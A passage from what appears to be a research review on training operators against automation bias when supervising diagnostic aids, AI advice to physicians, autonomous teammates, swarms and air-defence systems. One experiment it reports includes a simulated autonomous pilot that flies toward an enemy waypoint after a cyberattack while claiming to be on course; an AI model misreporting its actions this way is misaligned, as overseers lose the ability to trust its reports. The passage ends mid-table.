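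This seems to directly contradict the experiments on failure exposure, but Manzey, who helped write the review and also worked on the Berlin experiments, evidently saw no conflict. Two years after the review appeared, he and his colleagues wrote that experience of failures may be an effective countermeasure to automation bias, and they referred readers to the review when they suggested using such experience in training.

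Whether there is one depends on the kind of training and on what "prevented" means.

The experiments support the review on instructions. Bahner and colleagues warned every participant that the aid could fail, yet 80% of those who received only the warning missed the first silent fault. Participants in the experiment with 88 students also received a warning. Without an unwarned group, these experiments cannot show that warnings are useless, but they show that a warning alone leaves many people unprepared.

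On practice, Singh and colleagues' results are consistent with the review, though weak as support for it.

The review is right about failure-exposure training only if "prevented" means "eliminated". Training with missed alarms cut omission errors at the first miss from 80% to 18%, which still leaves about one person in five making the error. An early wrong diagnosis cut commission errors from 20% to 5%. No experiment found a method that stopped everyone from relying on the aid when it was wrong. If the sentence means that training has no effect on these errors, the results on missed alarms contradict it.

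The evidence suggests that experiencing failures in training reduces particular errors but doesn't remove the tendency behind them. People who had experienced missed alarms checked more often for faults that raised no alarm, but were no less inclined to accept the aid's diagnosis. Some people who checked everything still saw what the aid had led them to expect. A manager who took the review's sentence literally might drop failure exercises that would help. It would also be a mistake to treat operators as a dependable safeguard because they have done the exercises.

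If attention is the cause, the benefit of training should also shrink when operators are busy. The Berlin participants had two small extra tasks, but the experimenters did not test whether the effects of exposure held up as that load changed. An operator who supervises four collectives has much more to attend to, so the reductions could be smaller in that job than in AutoCAMS.

### Recent trials with doctors and AI

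Trials from 2025 and 2026 examined similar questions with doctors who receive advice from AI. Doctors with training or long experience still followed wrong advice. None of the trials described here measured how much the training helped, because none compared trained doctors with similar doctors who had not received it.

The most relevant study is a randomised trial of physicians who could choose whether to consult a language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compares the diagnoses of physicians who received erroneous recommendations with those of physicians who received error-free ones. The model was ChatGPT-4o, according to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025). All participants needed at least 10 hours of structured training in using a language model, including hands-on practice, according to FindATrial's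 listing, *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis*, so the trial had no untrained group.

According to Patel's healthcare innovation newsletter, *AI-Rx*, physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy. Those who received flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower overall and 18.3 points lower on the accuracy of their first-choice diagnosis. Patel concludes that training cannot solve the problem because automation bias operates at a deeper level than knowledge.

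That conclusion goes further than the design allows. The trial shows that bad advice still misled physicians after 10 hours of training. It can't show whether training reduced the harm, because we don't know how much untrained physicians would have lost. Training halved the loss if they would have lost 28 points, but had no effect if they would have lost 14. Patel also attributes the loss to "AI exposure", but both groups had access to AI advice, so the difference between them reflects the errors in that advice.

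A later trial randomised 72 AI-trained physicians to test a behavioural nudge intended to help them match their scrutiny to the accuracy of the advice. Each physician assessed six written cases alongside recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, some of which were deliberately flawed. Because all the physicians had been trained, the trial can measure the effect of adding the nudge but not the effect of the training.

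Medical schools have begun to combine teaching about AI's limits with practice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) reports a pilot in which second-year students attended a lecture on what AI can and cannot do and then used a web application with a chatbot for a diagnostic exercise. The comparison in the title, between reasoning with and without AI, cannot isolate the effect of the lecture because it does not compare students who attended the lecture with students who did not.

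*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised study of an AI assistant that made suggestions while physicians were still questioning a simulated patient. The study found a sign of over-reliance on the assistant but did not test training. The paper cites other research suggesting that language models may be more useful to doctors who also receive training in AI. However, such training could help doctors benefit more from good advice without making them better at rejecting bad advice, which is a different skill.

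Professional experience offers some protection against harmful reliance on automation, but evidently not enough. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

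| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. The experiment compared people by their experience of reading mammograms, which cannot be assigned at random and is different from experience of an AI system's failures. It had no group trained to deal with AI errors, so it did not test such training. It does suggest that expertise in the task helps people to notice bad advice. For an operator of a collective, the equivalent expertise would be the ability to judge a site or a formation without the collective's help.

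To measure the effect of AI training, researchers would have to assign some doctors to the training and others to none, give both groups correct and wrong advice, and compare how much accuracy each group lost when the advice was wrong. The Berlin experiments are older and smaller, and their comparison groups received a warning. But they provide better evidence on failure exposure than the newer trials because at least some of their participants did not experience the failures that others did.

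### Designing failure exercises for a collective

The results from alarm systems suggest several ways to design a course for operators of collectives, but each one needs to be tested with collectives.

Most importantly, training should cover each kind of error separately. If operators behave like Bahner and colleagues' participants, those who practise only with unreported conflicts between the testbed's collectives would learn to watch for conflicts but would be as likely as before to accept a poor target that the display outlines. The results of the 2016 experiment suggest the same caution.

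Trainees also need to find out that a failure has happened. A missed fault in AutoCAMS eventually pushes a value outside its limits, which the participant can see. A collective that settles on a poor site may give no such sign, especially if its vehicles never found the better one. The trainee would then count the failure as another success. Instructors therefore have to reveal the true values of all the targets after each exercise, which is easy in a simulator but may be impossible in the field.

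Bahner and colleagues' trainees met two misses in ten faults, which may be far more than a real system would produce. Operators who expected a collective to fail that often might override good decisions. Instructors could reduce this risk by telling trainees how often the real system fails and by mixing failures with runs in which the best response is to leave the collective alone.

One exercise before deployment may not be enough. In Manzey and colleagues' experiment, trust recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses over two hours. In the testbed, an operator could see 20 good choices in about 20 minutes. If operators' caution fades as they see more successes, and not only with time, instructors should base the timing of refresher exercises on how many decisions operators have supervised as well as how long ago they trained.

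## Does training work for people who supervise autonomous teammates and swarms?

Short training sessions have improved how people work with an autonomous teammate, and probably how they guide a swarm. These experiments measured performance, communication or trust. None measured harmful reliance, unlike the experiments on conventional aids, which recorded whether people caught the aid's mistakes.

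### Thirty crews and a scripted pilot

The evidence on autonomous teammates comes from *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021), a study of 30 three-person crews flying a simulated remotely piloted aircraft. Each crew had a navigator to plan the route, a photographer to photograph targets on the ground, and a pilot. Participants played the navigator and photographer. Someone working for the researchers played the pilot from another room, following a script, but the participants believed the pilot was a computer program with limited language skills.

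The script let the researchers make the pilot fail in the same way at set times. It also means the results concern people's reactions to an imitation of an autonomous teammate. There was only one teammate of this kind, and it exchanged text messages with the crew, which a collective would not do.

Each photograph required three exchanges. The navigator sent the pilot the target and any limits on speed or altitude. The pilot and photographer then agreed on an altitude and airspeed to suit the camera settings. Finally, the photographer told the others whether the picture was good, so that they could move on. Crews saved time when members sent this information before anyone asked for it.

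Every crew spent 30 minutes on slides and 40 minutes on a practice mission. Ten crews received each type of training:

- **Control training** covered the controls, the roles and the three exchanges.
- **Coordination training** also encouraged participants to share essential information. In the practice mission, the pilot set an example by waiting only 20 seconds before it sent or requested information, instead of 60.
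- **Trust-calibration training** also warned participants that the pilot was still in development, made mistakes and needed persistence. In the practice mission, the pilot was slow to respond, and a researcher told participants to send the message again because it might be malfunctioning.

Trust-calibration training was the closest to failure-exposure training, but trainees experienced only a mild failure, a delay. In the later missions, one pilot misunderstood messages and another gave false information.

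The crews then flew five 40-minute missions, with no failures in the first and two in each of the others. Johnson and colleagues distinguish automation failures, which affect the equipment, from autonomy failures, which affect the pilot's understanding or decisions. They excluded from the analysis one failure that combined both types.

| Type of failure | What went wrong | What the crew had to do |
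|---|---|---|
| Automation (four) | The photographer or the pilot lost flight data, the photographer could not send messages to the pilot, or all the screens shut down in sequence | Get the information from another workstation, pass messages through a teammate, or agree on the settings early |
| Autonomy (three) | The pilot did not understand a message, used the wrong speed and altitude, or flew towards an enemy waypoint after a simulated cyberattack while claiming to be on course | Keep sending the correct information or, in the cyberattack, alert an outside intelligence contact |

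The next table compares the two special forms of training with control training.

| Outcome | Coordination training | Trust-calibration training |
|---|---|---|
| Automation failures overcome | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Autonomy failures overcome | More (p = 0.024) | No improvement |
| Efficiency at photographing targets | Higher (p = 0.007) | No significant difference |
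| Information sent for each request | More (p = 0.030) | No significant difference |
| Agreement with "I trusted the pilot" after the last mission | No significant difference | Higher (p = 0.002) |
| Longer questionnaire about trust | No significant difference | No significant difference |

### What helped the crews

Johnson and colleagues found that coordination training helped with autonomy failures but not automation failures, and that trust-calibration training helped with neither. They had expected coordination training to help with automation failures and trust-calibration training to help with autonomy failures.

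Their explanation is that coordination training made crews faster at a routine. Autonomy failures mostly required people to keep sending the right information, which was part of that routine. Automation failures required an arrangement crews had not practised, such as sending messages through a teammate who did not normally handle them.

The scoring of failures may also have contributed. A crew got credit for overcoming a failure only if it took a good photograph within a limit of 5.5 to 10 minutes, so a fast crew had more time to spare even if it noticed the problem no sooner than a slow one. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same advantage should have helped with automation failures.

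The evidence is modest. Each group of ten crews faced only about 30 autonomy failures in total. The efficiency result looks more certain than it is because the statistical test used hundreds of separate targets from only 30 crews. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that the study may have been too small to detect some effects, so trust-calibration training may have had a benefit that they missed.

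The result for trust is harder to interpret. Trust is calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the system is, but the researchers didn't compare the ratings with any measure of the pilot's reliability. Crews with trust-calibration training kept about the same level of trust after several failures. Johnson and colleagues suggest that these crews may have expected failures all along. But if the warning had lowered their expectations, they should have reported less trust than the other crews after the first mission. The paper reports a difference between the groups only after the last one. Alternatively, the warning may have given crews a ready excuse for each failure, so they learned less from it.

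The study could not show whether training reduced harmful reliance. As Johnson and colleagues point out, only the pilot could steer the aircraft, so crews had to rely on it or give up. The cyberattack came closest to testing harmful reliance, because a crew that believed the pilot's messages would have let it fly to the wrong place. However, the analysis combines the cyberattack with the two comprehension failures. Separate results for the cyberattack would be more informative about reliance than the trust ratings are.

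The study suggests that knowing a system can fail helps people little unless they have also practised the response. Coordination training gave crews a habit that happened to suit some of the failures. Members of a collective do not converse with the operator, so the training has no direct equivalent there, but instructors could similarly have operators practise the commands that correct each failure.

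### Guiding a swarm without an overview

Studies of training for actual swarm control are smaller. In *Human-Robot Swarm Interaction with Limited Situational Awareness* (Kapellmann-Zafra, Salomons and colleagues, 2016), people had to gather 25 simulated robots into one cluster. Each robot turned on the spot if it saw another robot and otherwise drove backwards in a circle. This rule is enough to bring the robots together in an open arena, but in the experiment two walls divided the arena into three areas connected only at the ends, so the robots tended to form separate clusters.

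The operator normally could not see the whole arena. They connected to one randomly chosen robot at a time and could request a small picture from its camera or read its other sensors. They could drive that robot, and could switch it and every robot linked to it between three behaviours: gathering, following any robot they saw, and stopping to count how many robots were connected.

Thirty-five untrained students saw a ten-minute presentation but had no practice. Another three people practised for 60 minutes, completing five or six trials. Three members of the development team, who had several hours of training, served as experts. Everyone then completed three ten-minute trials. Sixteen of the students had a bird's-eye view in their first trial only. The table gives the average share of robots in the largest cluster at the end.

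| Group | People | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, never had an overview | 19 | 45% | 53% | 51% |
| Untrained, overview in trial 1 only | 16 | 90% | 49% | 59% |
| Trained for 60 minutes | 3 | 69% | 65% | 57% |
| Experts from the development team | 3 | 76% | 80% | 99% |

Without an operator, 42% of the robots ended up in the largest cluster. Untrained people with an overview got 90% of them into it, so the controls were adequate. The same people did much worse in the next trial, when they lost the overview, so their difficulty was knowing where the robots were and what they were doing.

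Kapellmann-Zafra and colleagues compared each group with software that issued random commands in the same proportions as an average participant. Trained people and experts did significantly better than the software, but untrained people without an overview did not. The researchers take this as evidence of learning, which is plausible, but they did not test the trained group directly against the untrained groups, and a significant result for one group but not another does not show that the two groups differ.

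The trained group averaged 64% over its three trials, compared with 50% for people who never had an overview. But its scores fell from trial to trial, and in the last trial it did slightly worse than the untrained people who had once had an overview. The group had only three people, so one person's luck or talent could explain much of the difference. The experts' results are stronger, but they had helped develop the system, so their scores can't show what a course would achieve for someone else.

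### What the experienced operators did differently

The command logs are more useful than the scores for designing a course. Trained people and experts spent more of their time reading sensors and less driving robots. *Human-Swarm Robot Interaction with Different Awareness Constraints* (Kapellmann Zafra, 2018), a fuller account of the experiment, adds that the experts changed the robots' behaviour more often than the other groups, although all groups spent about the same share of their time doing so. Changing the behaviour let the experts influence many robots at once instead of moving each one individually.

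Experienced operators also waited longer before their first command. The experts waited 43 seconds on average and the trained group 11.5 seconds, compared with 5.6 seconds for people who never had an overview. Waiting let the robots form small clusters, which were easier to lead through the gaps. This agrees with the timing experiments, in which people learned to delay a command, but the researchers did not vary the wait to measure how much it helped.

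People who had an overview of the swarm in their first trial waited 11.5 seconds in that trial but only 3.4 seconds in later ones. They had seen the swarm organise itself, but didn't allow time for this once they could no longer watch it. Kapellmann-Zafra and colleagues conclude that seeing the whole swarm once did not help people to learn.

That conclusion may be too strong, because the two untrained groups had different amounts of practice without an overview. In their first trial without one, people who had already seen the whole swarm gathered 49% of the robots, compared with 45% for those who hadn't. In the second such trial, the figures were 59% and 53%. These differences are small and could be due to chance, but a modest benefit is still possible. Instructors should let trainees practise with the same limited display they will use on the job. They could show the overview afterwards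 as a replay, so trainees can compare what they believed with what the swarm was doing. The study didn't test this, because participants saw the overview only while they were working.

### A general warning and a specific instruction

Kapellmann Zafra also tested 50 people who had neither full knowledge of the task nor an overview. Six simulated robots automatically pushed red objects into a cluster in one half of an arena. The operator could take over one robot at a time without much effect on the others' work. Two more objects lay in the other half, behind a wall with a 30-centimetre gap, and the robots had no rule for finding the gap.

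All participants received the same training. They saw a ten-minute presentation, had up to ten minutes to drive a robot through a maze, and watched a two-minute video of the robots clustering objects. The video showed only the half of the arena where the robots started. In the first five-minute trial, everyone was told to cluster all the red objects. In the second trial, three groups each received different extra information.

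| Extra information in the second trial | People whose robots reached the hidden area |
|---|---|
| There are eight objects in total | 3 of 17 |
| The arena might have changed | 3 of 16 |
| Find the missing objects inside the hidden area | 8 of 17 |

People who knew about the hidden area were more likely to reach it than the other two groups combined (p = 0.034). In two of the other groups' six successes, the operator didn't realise that the robot had entered a new area. Three robots moving at random found the gap in about 40% of simulated runs, so people given a vague hint explored less effectively than the random robots.

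Nine of the 33 participants who had not heard of the hidden area took a clear picture of the gap but never went through it. Some people in the experiments with diagnostic aids also failed to use evidence they had, following the aid even after opening readings that contradicted it. The cause may be different for the nine participants, because nobody had asked them to look for an opening.

This suggests that a course on failures would help operators more by telling them to "look for a distant site with high value and little support" than by warning them that "the collective may favour a poor site". The comparison is imperfect because the third group received a new objective and not just a clearer warning. Kapellmann Zafra also can't show how much the training contributed, because he had no untrained group. He checked the training by comparing the two trials and found that people issued similar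 numbers of commands in both, but that would also happen if the training had taught them nothing.

Neither swarm study measured reliance. The 2016 experiment recorded the robots' positions and the operators' commands. The later one used a questionnaire about curiosity, the difficulty of controlling a robot and the difficulty of understanding its surroundings. Researchers can't infer reliance from the command logs, because an operator who leaves a swarm alone may be waiting for it to settle or failing to notice that it is stuck. To tell these apart, they would have to record what the operator checked during that time and determine whether intervening then would have helped.

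### Training that adapts to the operator

If untrained operators struggle for different reasons, lessons that adjust to each trainee might help. *On the Importance of Adaptive Operator Training in Human-Swarm Interaction* (Rockbach, Witte and Bennewitz, 2020) proposes such training for swarm operators. It is meant to improve mission performance, increase operators' understanding of swarm dynamics, and help them divide their mental effort between simple and complex demands. The paper's example is neglect benevolence, where an operator has to learn when a swarm needs time before the next command.

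The abstract does not specify the signal that would drive the adaptation. For neglect benevolence, an obvious candidate is the gap between when the trainee acts and the best time to act, which software can calculate for some simple swarms. A trainee who always acts too early could then practise with more swarms that need time to settle, and one who waits too long could practise with swarms that drift off course. Rockbach and colleagues say that future experiments must show whether their ideas are useful.

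*Cognitive Load-Based Curriculum Adaption in Human-Machine Teaming Training Scenarios* (McConville, Marcus and colleagues, 2025) describes a more detailed design, a simulator in which the trainee drives a control vehicle that herds a swarm of autonomous vehicles to a goal. The software generates each exercise from four numbers between 0 and 4, which set the number of vehicles, how widely they are scattered, and the density and size of the obstacles. A path-finding algorithm then plans a course from the easiest exercise, (0, 0, 0, 0), to the hardest, (4, 4, 4, 4). In the example course of 20 exercises, the trainee first practises collecting vehicles, then driving them past obstacles, and finally both together.

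After each exercise, the simulator estimates the trainee's mental load from heart rate variability, the skin's electrical response and a standard workload questionnaire. This estimate and the trainee's performance together determine whether the trainee moves on, repeats the exercise or gets an easier version. This is meant to keep trainees from being bored or overwhelmed.

McConville and colleagues report no tests with trainees, so their paper does not provide the evidence that Rockbach and colleagues asked for. The design is also limited as preparation for failures, because none of its four numbers controls how the swarm fails and the display always shows every vehicle, obstacle and goal accurately. A developer could add one number for the severity of a failure and another for the quality of the information displayed.

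The measure of load is a more serious problem. A complacent trainee who has stopped checking a swarm that always works would probably show low load and good results, and so would a skilled trainee who checks efficiently. The simulator could move both on to harder exercises, although the complacent trainee needs to experience a failure first. To train people against harmful reliance, the software would also need to record what trainees check.

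### Would failure exposure work with collectives?

None of the studies described here compared how different kinds of training affect harmful reliance on a collective. The case for failure-exposure training with collectives therefore depends on whether results from conventional aids transfer. The following judgements about that are inferences.

A failure during training changes what operators do later only if they notice it, attribute it to the system and learn which check would have revealed it. Each of these steps is harder with a collective.

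**Many partial failures** should weaken the effect. A diagnosis is usually right or wrong, but a collective can lose ten vehicles and still choose the best site. Frequent small failures might help keep operators alert by interrupting the long runs of success that encourage complacency. But if only one partial failure in ten spoils a decision, trainees could reasonably conclude that such failures don't matter. Instructors would have to teach them which ones do, for example by showing that losing ten vehicles matters much more when no others have visited the best site.

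Training is also harder because a collective can fail in many ways. Exposure to failures seems to protect people mainly against the kinds they have met, and a fixed-length course could cover each kind only briefly.

**Delayed effects** should also weaken it, because people learn less easily from a mistake when its consequences arrive late. In the testbed, an operator typically sees about three other decisions while one collective deliberates, and may not connect a poor result with a sign they overlooked at the start. A simulator can reduce this problem by replaying the moment when the sign first appeared. Operators will not have replays during a mission, so experience on the job may do less to keep them cautious than it would with a conventional aid.

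**The lack of a clear moment of failure** may weaken exposure the most. A swarm can deteriorate gradually, whereas an alarm marks when to check a diagnosis, and even a silent fault in the simulated life-support system had a definite start. The operators in Walker's trust experiment may not have noticed simulated faults of this kind, and people can't learn to be careful from a failure they don't notice.

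This problem is less severe when the operator has to approve a decision. In the testbed, instructors could teach operators to compare a target with every other visible one before they issue *decide*. A flock has no such decision point, so operators would need a routine, such as checking the swarm's spread and direction at fixed intervals. Instructors would have to teach this routine along with the failure.

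Training could be more or less effective when outcomes depend on the operator's own commands. Trainees can experiment with a collective, for example by withholding a command to see whether the group recovers. This may teach them more than watching an aid fail, because they learn what causes the failure as well as what it looks like. But they may also misidentify the cause. An operator might blame their own command for the collective's bad decision, then intervene less next time and accept another bad decision. Operators might also start to override good decisions if they blame the collective for the effect of a bad command.

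Extra checking can also do harm in the testbed that it could not do in the life-support simulation, where opening a reading left the system unchanged. Opening an information window in the testbed is equally harmless, but using *investigate* to learn more about a target adds to that target's support. Training that makes people more suspicious could therefore make the collective's decisions worse, unless it also teaches them to check without issuing commands.

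A simulator could help trainees identify why a run failed by repeating it without their commands. Several repetitions would be needed because chance affects which sites the vehicles find first. If the collective still chose the poor site in most repetitions, the trainee should have intervened earlier or differently. If it usually chose the best site, the trainee's commands probably caused the failure.

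## What do accidents, field trials and regulations show about operator training?

Accidents show how trained crews behaved when a real system failed and lives were at stake. The most useful cases come from air defence, where the US Army and Navy prepared crews differently for similar automated weapons. These weapons are conventional automation, not collectives. Their accidents suggest that poor training can leave people unable to supervise a machine, but they do not show how much harm better training would have prevented.

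### Two similar systems and two ways of using them

The Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors towards them. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compared the two for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In both systems, operators can identify and engage targets themselves, act on the system's recommendations, or let the system fire automatically unless someone stops it.

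| | Army, Patriot | Navy, AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Use of automation | Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Several qualified sailors help to identify each radar track, and can do so by hand even in an autonomous mode |
| Training | Critics said it favoured drills over judgement | A 1991 manual warned that identification equipment could fail, and stressed the crew's responsibility |
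| Tendency | Trust the system and engage early | Prefer human decisions |
| Accident | In 2003, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people | In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation's training, doctrine and staffing can increase or reduce automation bias. They don't claim that the Navy's approach is safe, and the Vincennes accident was by far the deadlier of the two.

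### The Patriot incidents of 2003

The incidents took place in March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. In the first shootdown, a Patriot unit classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew had less than 10 seconds to decide. In the second, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, and a Patriot interceptor destroyed a US Navy F/A-18. In a third incident, a US fighter bombed a Patriot radar that had mistakenly tracked it.

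*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the F/A-18 shootdown happened. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, led the Army Research Laboratory's assessment of the incidents.

1. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders put the launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire.
2. Electromagnetic interference produced the false missile track.
3. The tactical director at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them.
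4. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.
5. The interceptor looked for a ballistic missile near its target and found the F/A-18.

The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot what the order would do in that mode. A command's effect on a collective also depends on the collective's current state, so instructors should have trainees practise each command in several states.

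Patriot's friendly-fire record looks worse per engagement than per flight. Two of the 11 engagements by US units (18%) hit friendly aircraft, but coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one flight in 20,000. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. But it also found that the system's largely automatic operation, with operators trained to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks better than skies with about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

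### What investigators said about training

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reviews the Army's work on human factors. It reports that the Army knew from tests before the war that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but that this information never reached operator training.

The Army's board of inquiry criticised training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), an Army briefing also found that 12 years of focusing on ballistic missiles had weakened some of the skills control officers needed to keep track of aircraft.

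The Defense Science Board recommended simulations with confusing scenarios and unannounced surprises. This resembles failure-exposure training, which the experiments on automated aids support. But the Board found faults that Patriot training could not have fixed. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, and units often lacked the links to share sensor data. The Board adds that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

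A later test shows that changing the system may not be enough either. In 2005 and 2006, the Army prepared a unit to test new Patriot software and a new command centre meant to give crews a better picture of the airspace. The crews completed their training events but did not reach the performance objectives. Hawley reports that friendly-fire engagements and the conditions that lead to them were still far too frequent during the test. The poor training may have contributed, but the test had no well-trained unit for comparison.

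By 2017, Patriot courses included incidents like those of 2003 and taught trainees how to question the system's classifications. Hawley considers this an improvement but writes that the Army had not substantially lengthened the training. A clean record since then would be weak evidence that the new content works, because the Army also added more oversight of firing decisions and the Air Force has kept the authority to approve Patriot's shots.

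### Why the comparison cannot isolate training

The Army and Navy differed in default modes, staffing and doctrine as well as training, and any of these could explain a difference in how crews relied on the automation. A few accidents also cannot show how often crews trained each way handled a confusing track correctly.

The Navy training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote appeared three years after the Vincennes accident, so it cannot show how that crew had trained. The Navy may have written the manual's warnings because of the accident.

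The Vincennes is also not a clear case of under-reliance. AEGIS correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. The crew were fighting Iranian ships at the time and may have misread or overlooked the information rather than distrusted it, although Kahn and colleagues present the error as a bias against automation. Research they cite also points to the display's design and to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what fits an existing belief.

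The 1991 manual also shows that scepticism about equipment does not necessarily make people cautious. It warned that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft could malfunction, and told crews to send aircraft to look at the contact. But if time was short and no correct reply came, crews were to assume the contact was an enemy. A course on failures must therefore teach operators that the system can be wrong and how to respond safely when they are uncertain.

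Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, instead traces the Vincennes and Patriot accidents to early decisions about software requirements and to weak ties between developers and crews. He argues that the military often consults operators too late in software development to change the basic design, which produces confusing interfaces and leaves faults hidden until the system is in use. If he is right, both services gave their crews systems that made mistakes likely, whatever training the crews had received.

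Another of Ding's examples suggests that design and training can also fail for the same reason. In 1991, a Patriot failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 US soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A timing error made the Patriot's tracking less precise the longer its computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the system for long periods without restarting it. Correcting the software was the right solution, but a clear instruction to restart the computer regularly might have prevented the deaths until the correction arrived. Crews could only follow such an instruction if developers told them about the fault.

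### The OFFSET field trials

Air defence crews supervise one system at a time, so their accidents provide little evidence about controlling many vehicles. The largest trials described here took place in OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes the system Northrop Grumman built for it. The company maintained more than 250 small air and ground vehicles and demonstrated the system at five military ranges over four years. In the final trial, in November 2021, one user controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground.

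The user gave high-level commands, called tactics, through gestures on a laptop, touchscreen or headset. Software broke each tactic into simpler behaviours for the vehicles. Taranta and colleagues write that "multi-robot system" is more accurate than "swarm", so the results apply only partly to collectives that coordinate through local rules.

The user could not have supervised each of the 174 vehicles separately. If each vehicle needed 15 seconds of attention, it would have to work alone for about 43 minutes while the user attended to the others. The time an operator can leave a vehicle alone is called its neglect tolerance. Even a one-second look at every vehicle would take almost three minutes. Operators at this scale have to check groups and look for exceptions, so their training should cover what a failing group looks like.

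The number of vehicles per user can also leave out other people's work. In a crew of three, a commander could set the objectives, a swarm operator could choose the tactics and a swarm health engineer could watch for failing vehicles. Each would need different preparation. The engineer would have to recognise when faults in single vehicles threaten the group, and the operator would have to know which tactics remain safe after those vehicles are lost. They would also need to practise together, because a warning from the engineer is useful only if the operator understands it in time. An organisation that copied the ratio of 174 vehicles to one user without the supporting roles would give one person all of these tasks.

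The trials tested whether one person could command a large group of physical vehicles during mock missions, and the final demonstration suggests that this is possible. It does not show how much preparation a new operator would need. It also does not measure harmful reliance, because it does not show whether operators accept unsuitable tactics and overlook failing vehicles.

Field trials can still reveal failures that a training course should cover. Another OFFSET team connected its vehicles through central access points. A vehicle that lost its connection could not communicate with its neighbours, which increased the risk of collisions. Northrop Grumman's vehicles depended less on access points because they could send messages directly to each other. Operators of the system with access points would need to learn that a lost connection could lead to a collision, not just a gap in the display.

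### What the rules require

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 covers autonomy in weapon systems. Its 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. The armed services must establish training and review it periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the system's capabilities and limits in realistic conditions. The interface must also be readily understandable to trained operators. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, so it would not apply to an unarmed search swarm.

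The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. As adopted in 2024, Article 4 requires organisations that provide or use AI systems to take measures to ensure, as far as they can, that their staff have enough "AI literacy". These measures must take account of people's experience and the setting in which they use the system. The article took effect in February 2025 and does not prescribe a particular course or test. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that would replace this duty with one on the Commission and the member states to encourage such measures. Organisations should therefore check the amended article before relying on the 2024 wording.

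Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, which providers must design so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

A swarm that sorts casualties would probably count as high-risk, because the Act puts emergency patient triage in that category, but one that only maps flood damage might not. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review (July 2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as triage and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that existing safety laws cover.

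A legal duty to train operators does not show that training works. An organisation could try to meet the requirement on automation bias with a lecture, but the Berlin experiments showed that a warning alone leaves many people unprepared. The Patriot crews who completed their training events without reaching the performance objectives also show that attending a course does not ensure operators can do the job.

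Requirements for human control can be just as weak in practice. Hawley writes that for about 20 years air defence systems had to operate under "positive human control", a term nobody clearly defined. Developers and users claimed to comply even when this meant little more than having someone at the controls. Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users' understanding, which would help only if candidates had to pass a realistic test.

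### Can training shift blame to the operator?

A training certificate could also make it easier to blame an operator for a failure they could not have prevented. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) reviews research on the ethics of human-swarm teams in disaster response. It uses Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for the person nearest the system who takes the blame for failures that a wider organisation caused.

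Longo applies this argument to human supervision in general, but it can extend to training. In one of his examples, a triage system shows a casualty's category with a single confidence score that hides how unreliable the reading is. The log records that the operator approved the category, but not what they could have known. If the operator had attended a lesson on faulty readings, an investigator could more easily conclude that they should have caught the error.

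The Patriot case gives this objection some support. The board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he did not stop the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought this unwarranted, partly because it relied on hindsight and partly because the crews had done what they had been trained to do. In his 2007 review, he also found that people involved in Patriot's development often dismissed human performance problems as training issues to solve later, and that most of these problems never received attention. Developers had a reason to leave the problems alone because they expected training to solve them, which is one danger of putting training ahead of design in the system safety order of precedence.

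However, leaving operators untrained would not protect them from blame, and would make them less able to prevent harm. Training can help make it fair to hold operators responsible if they also have the information, time and authority to intervene. Longo cites four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues. The table applies these conditions to collectives, and its last two columns are inferences.

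| Condition | How training can help | What else the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
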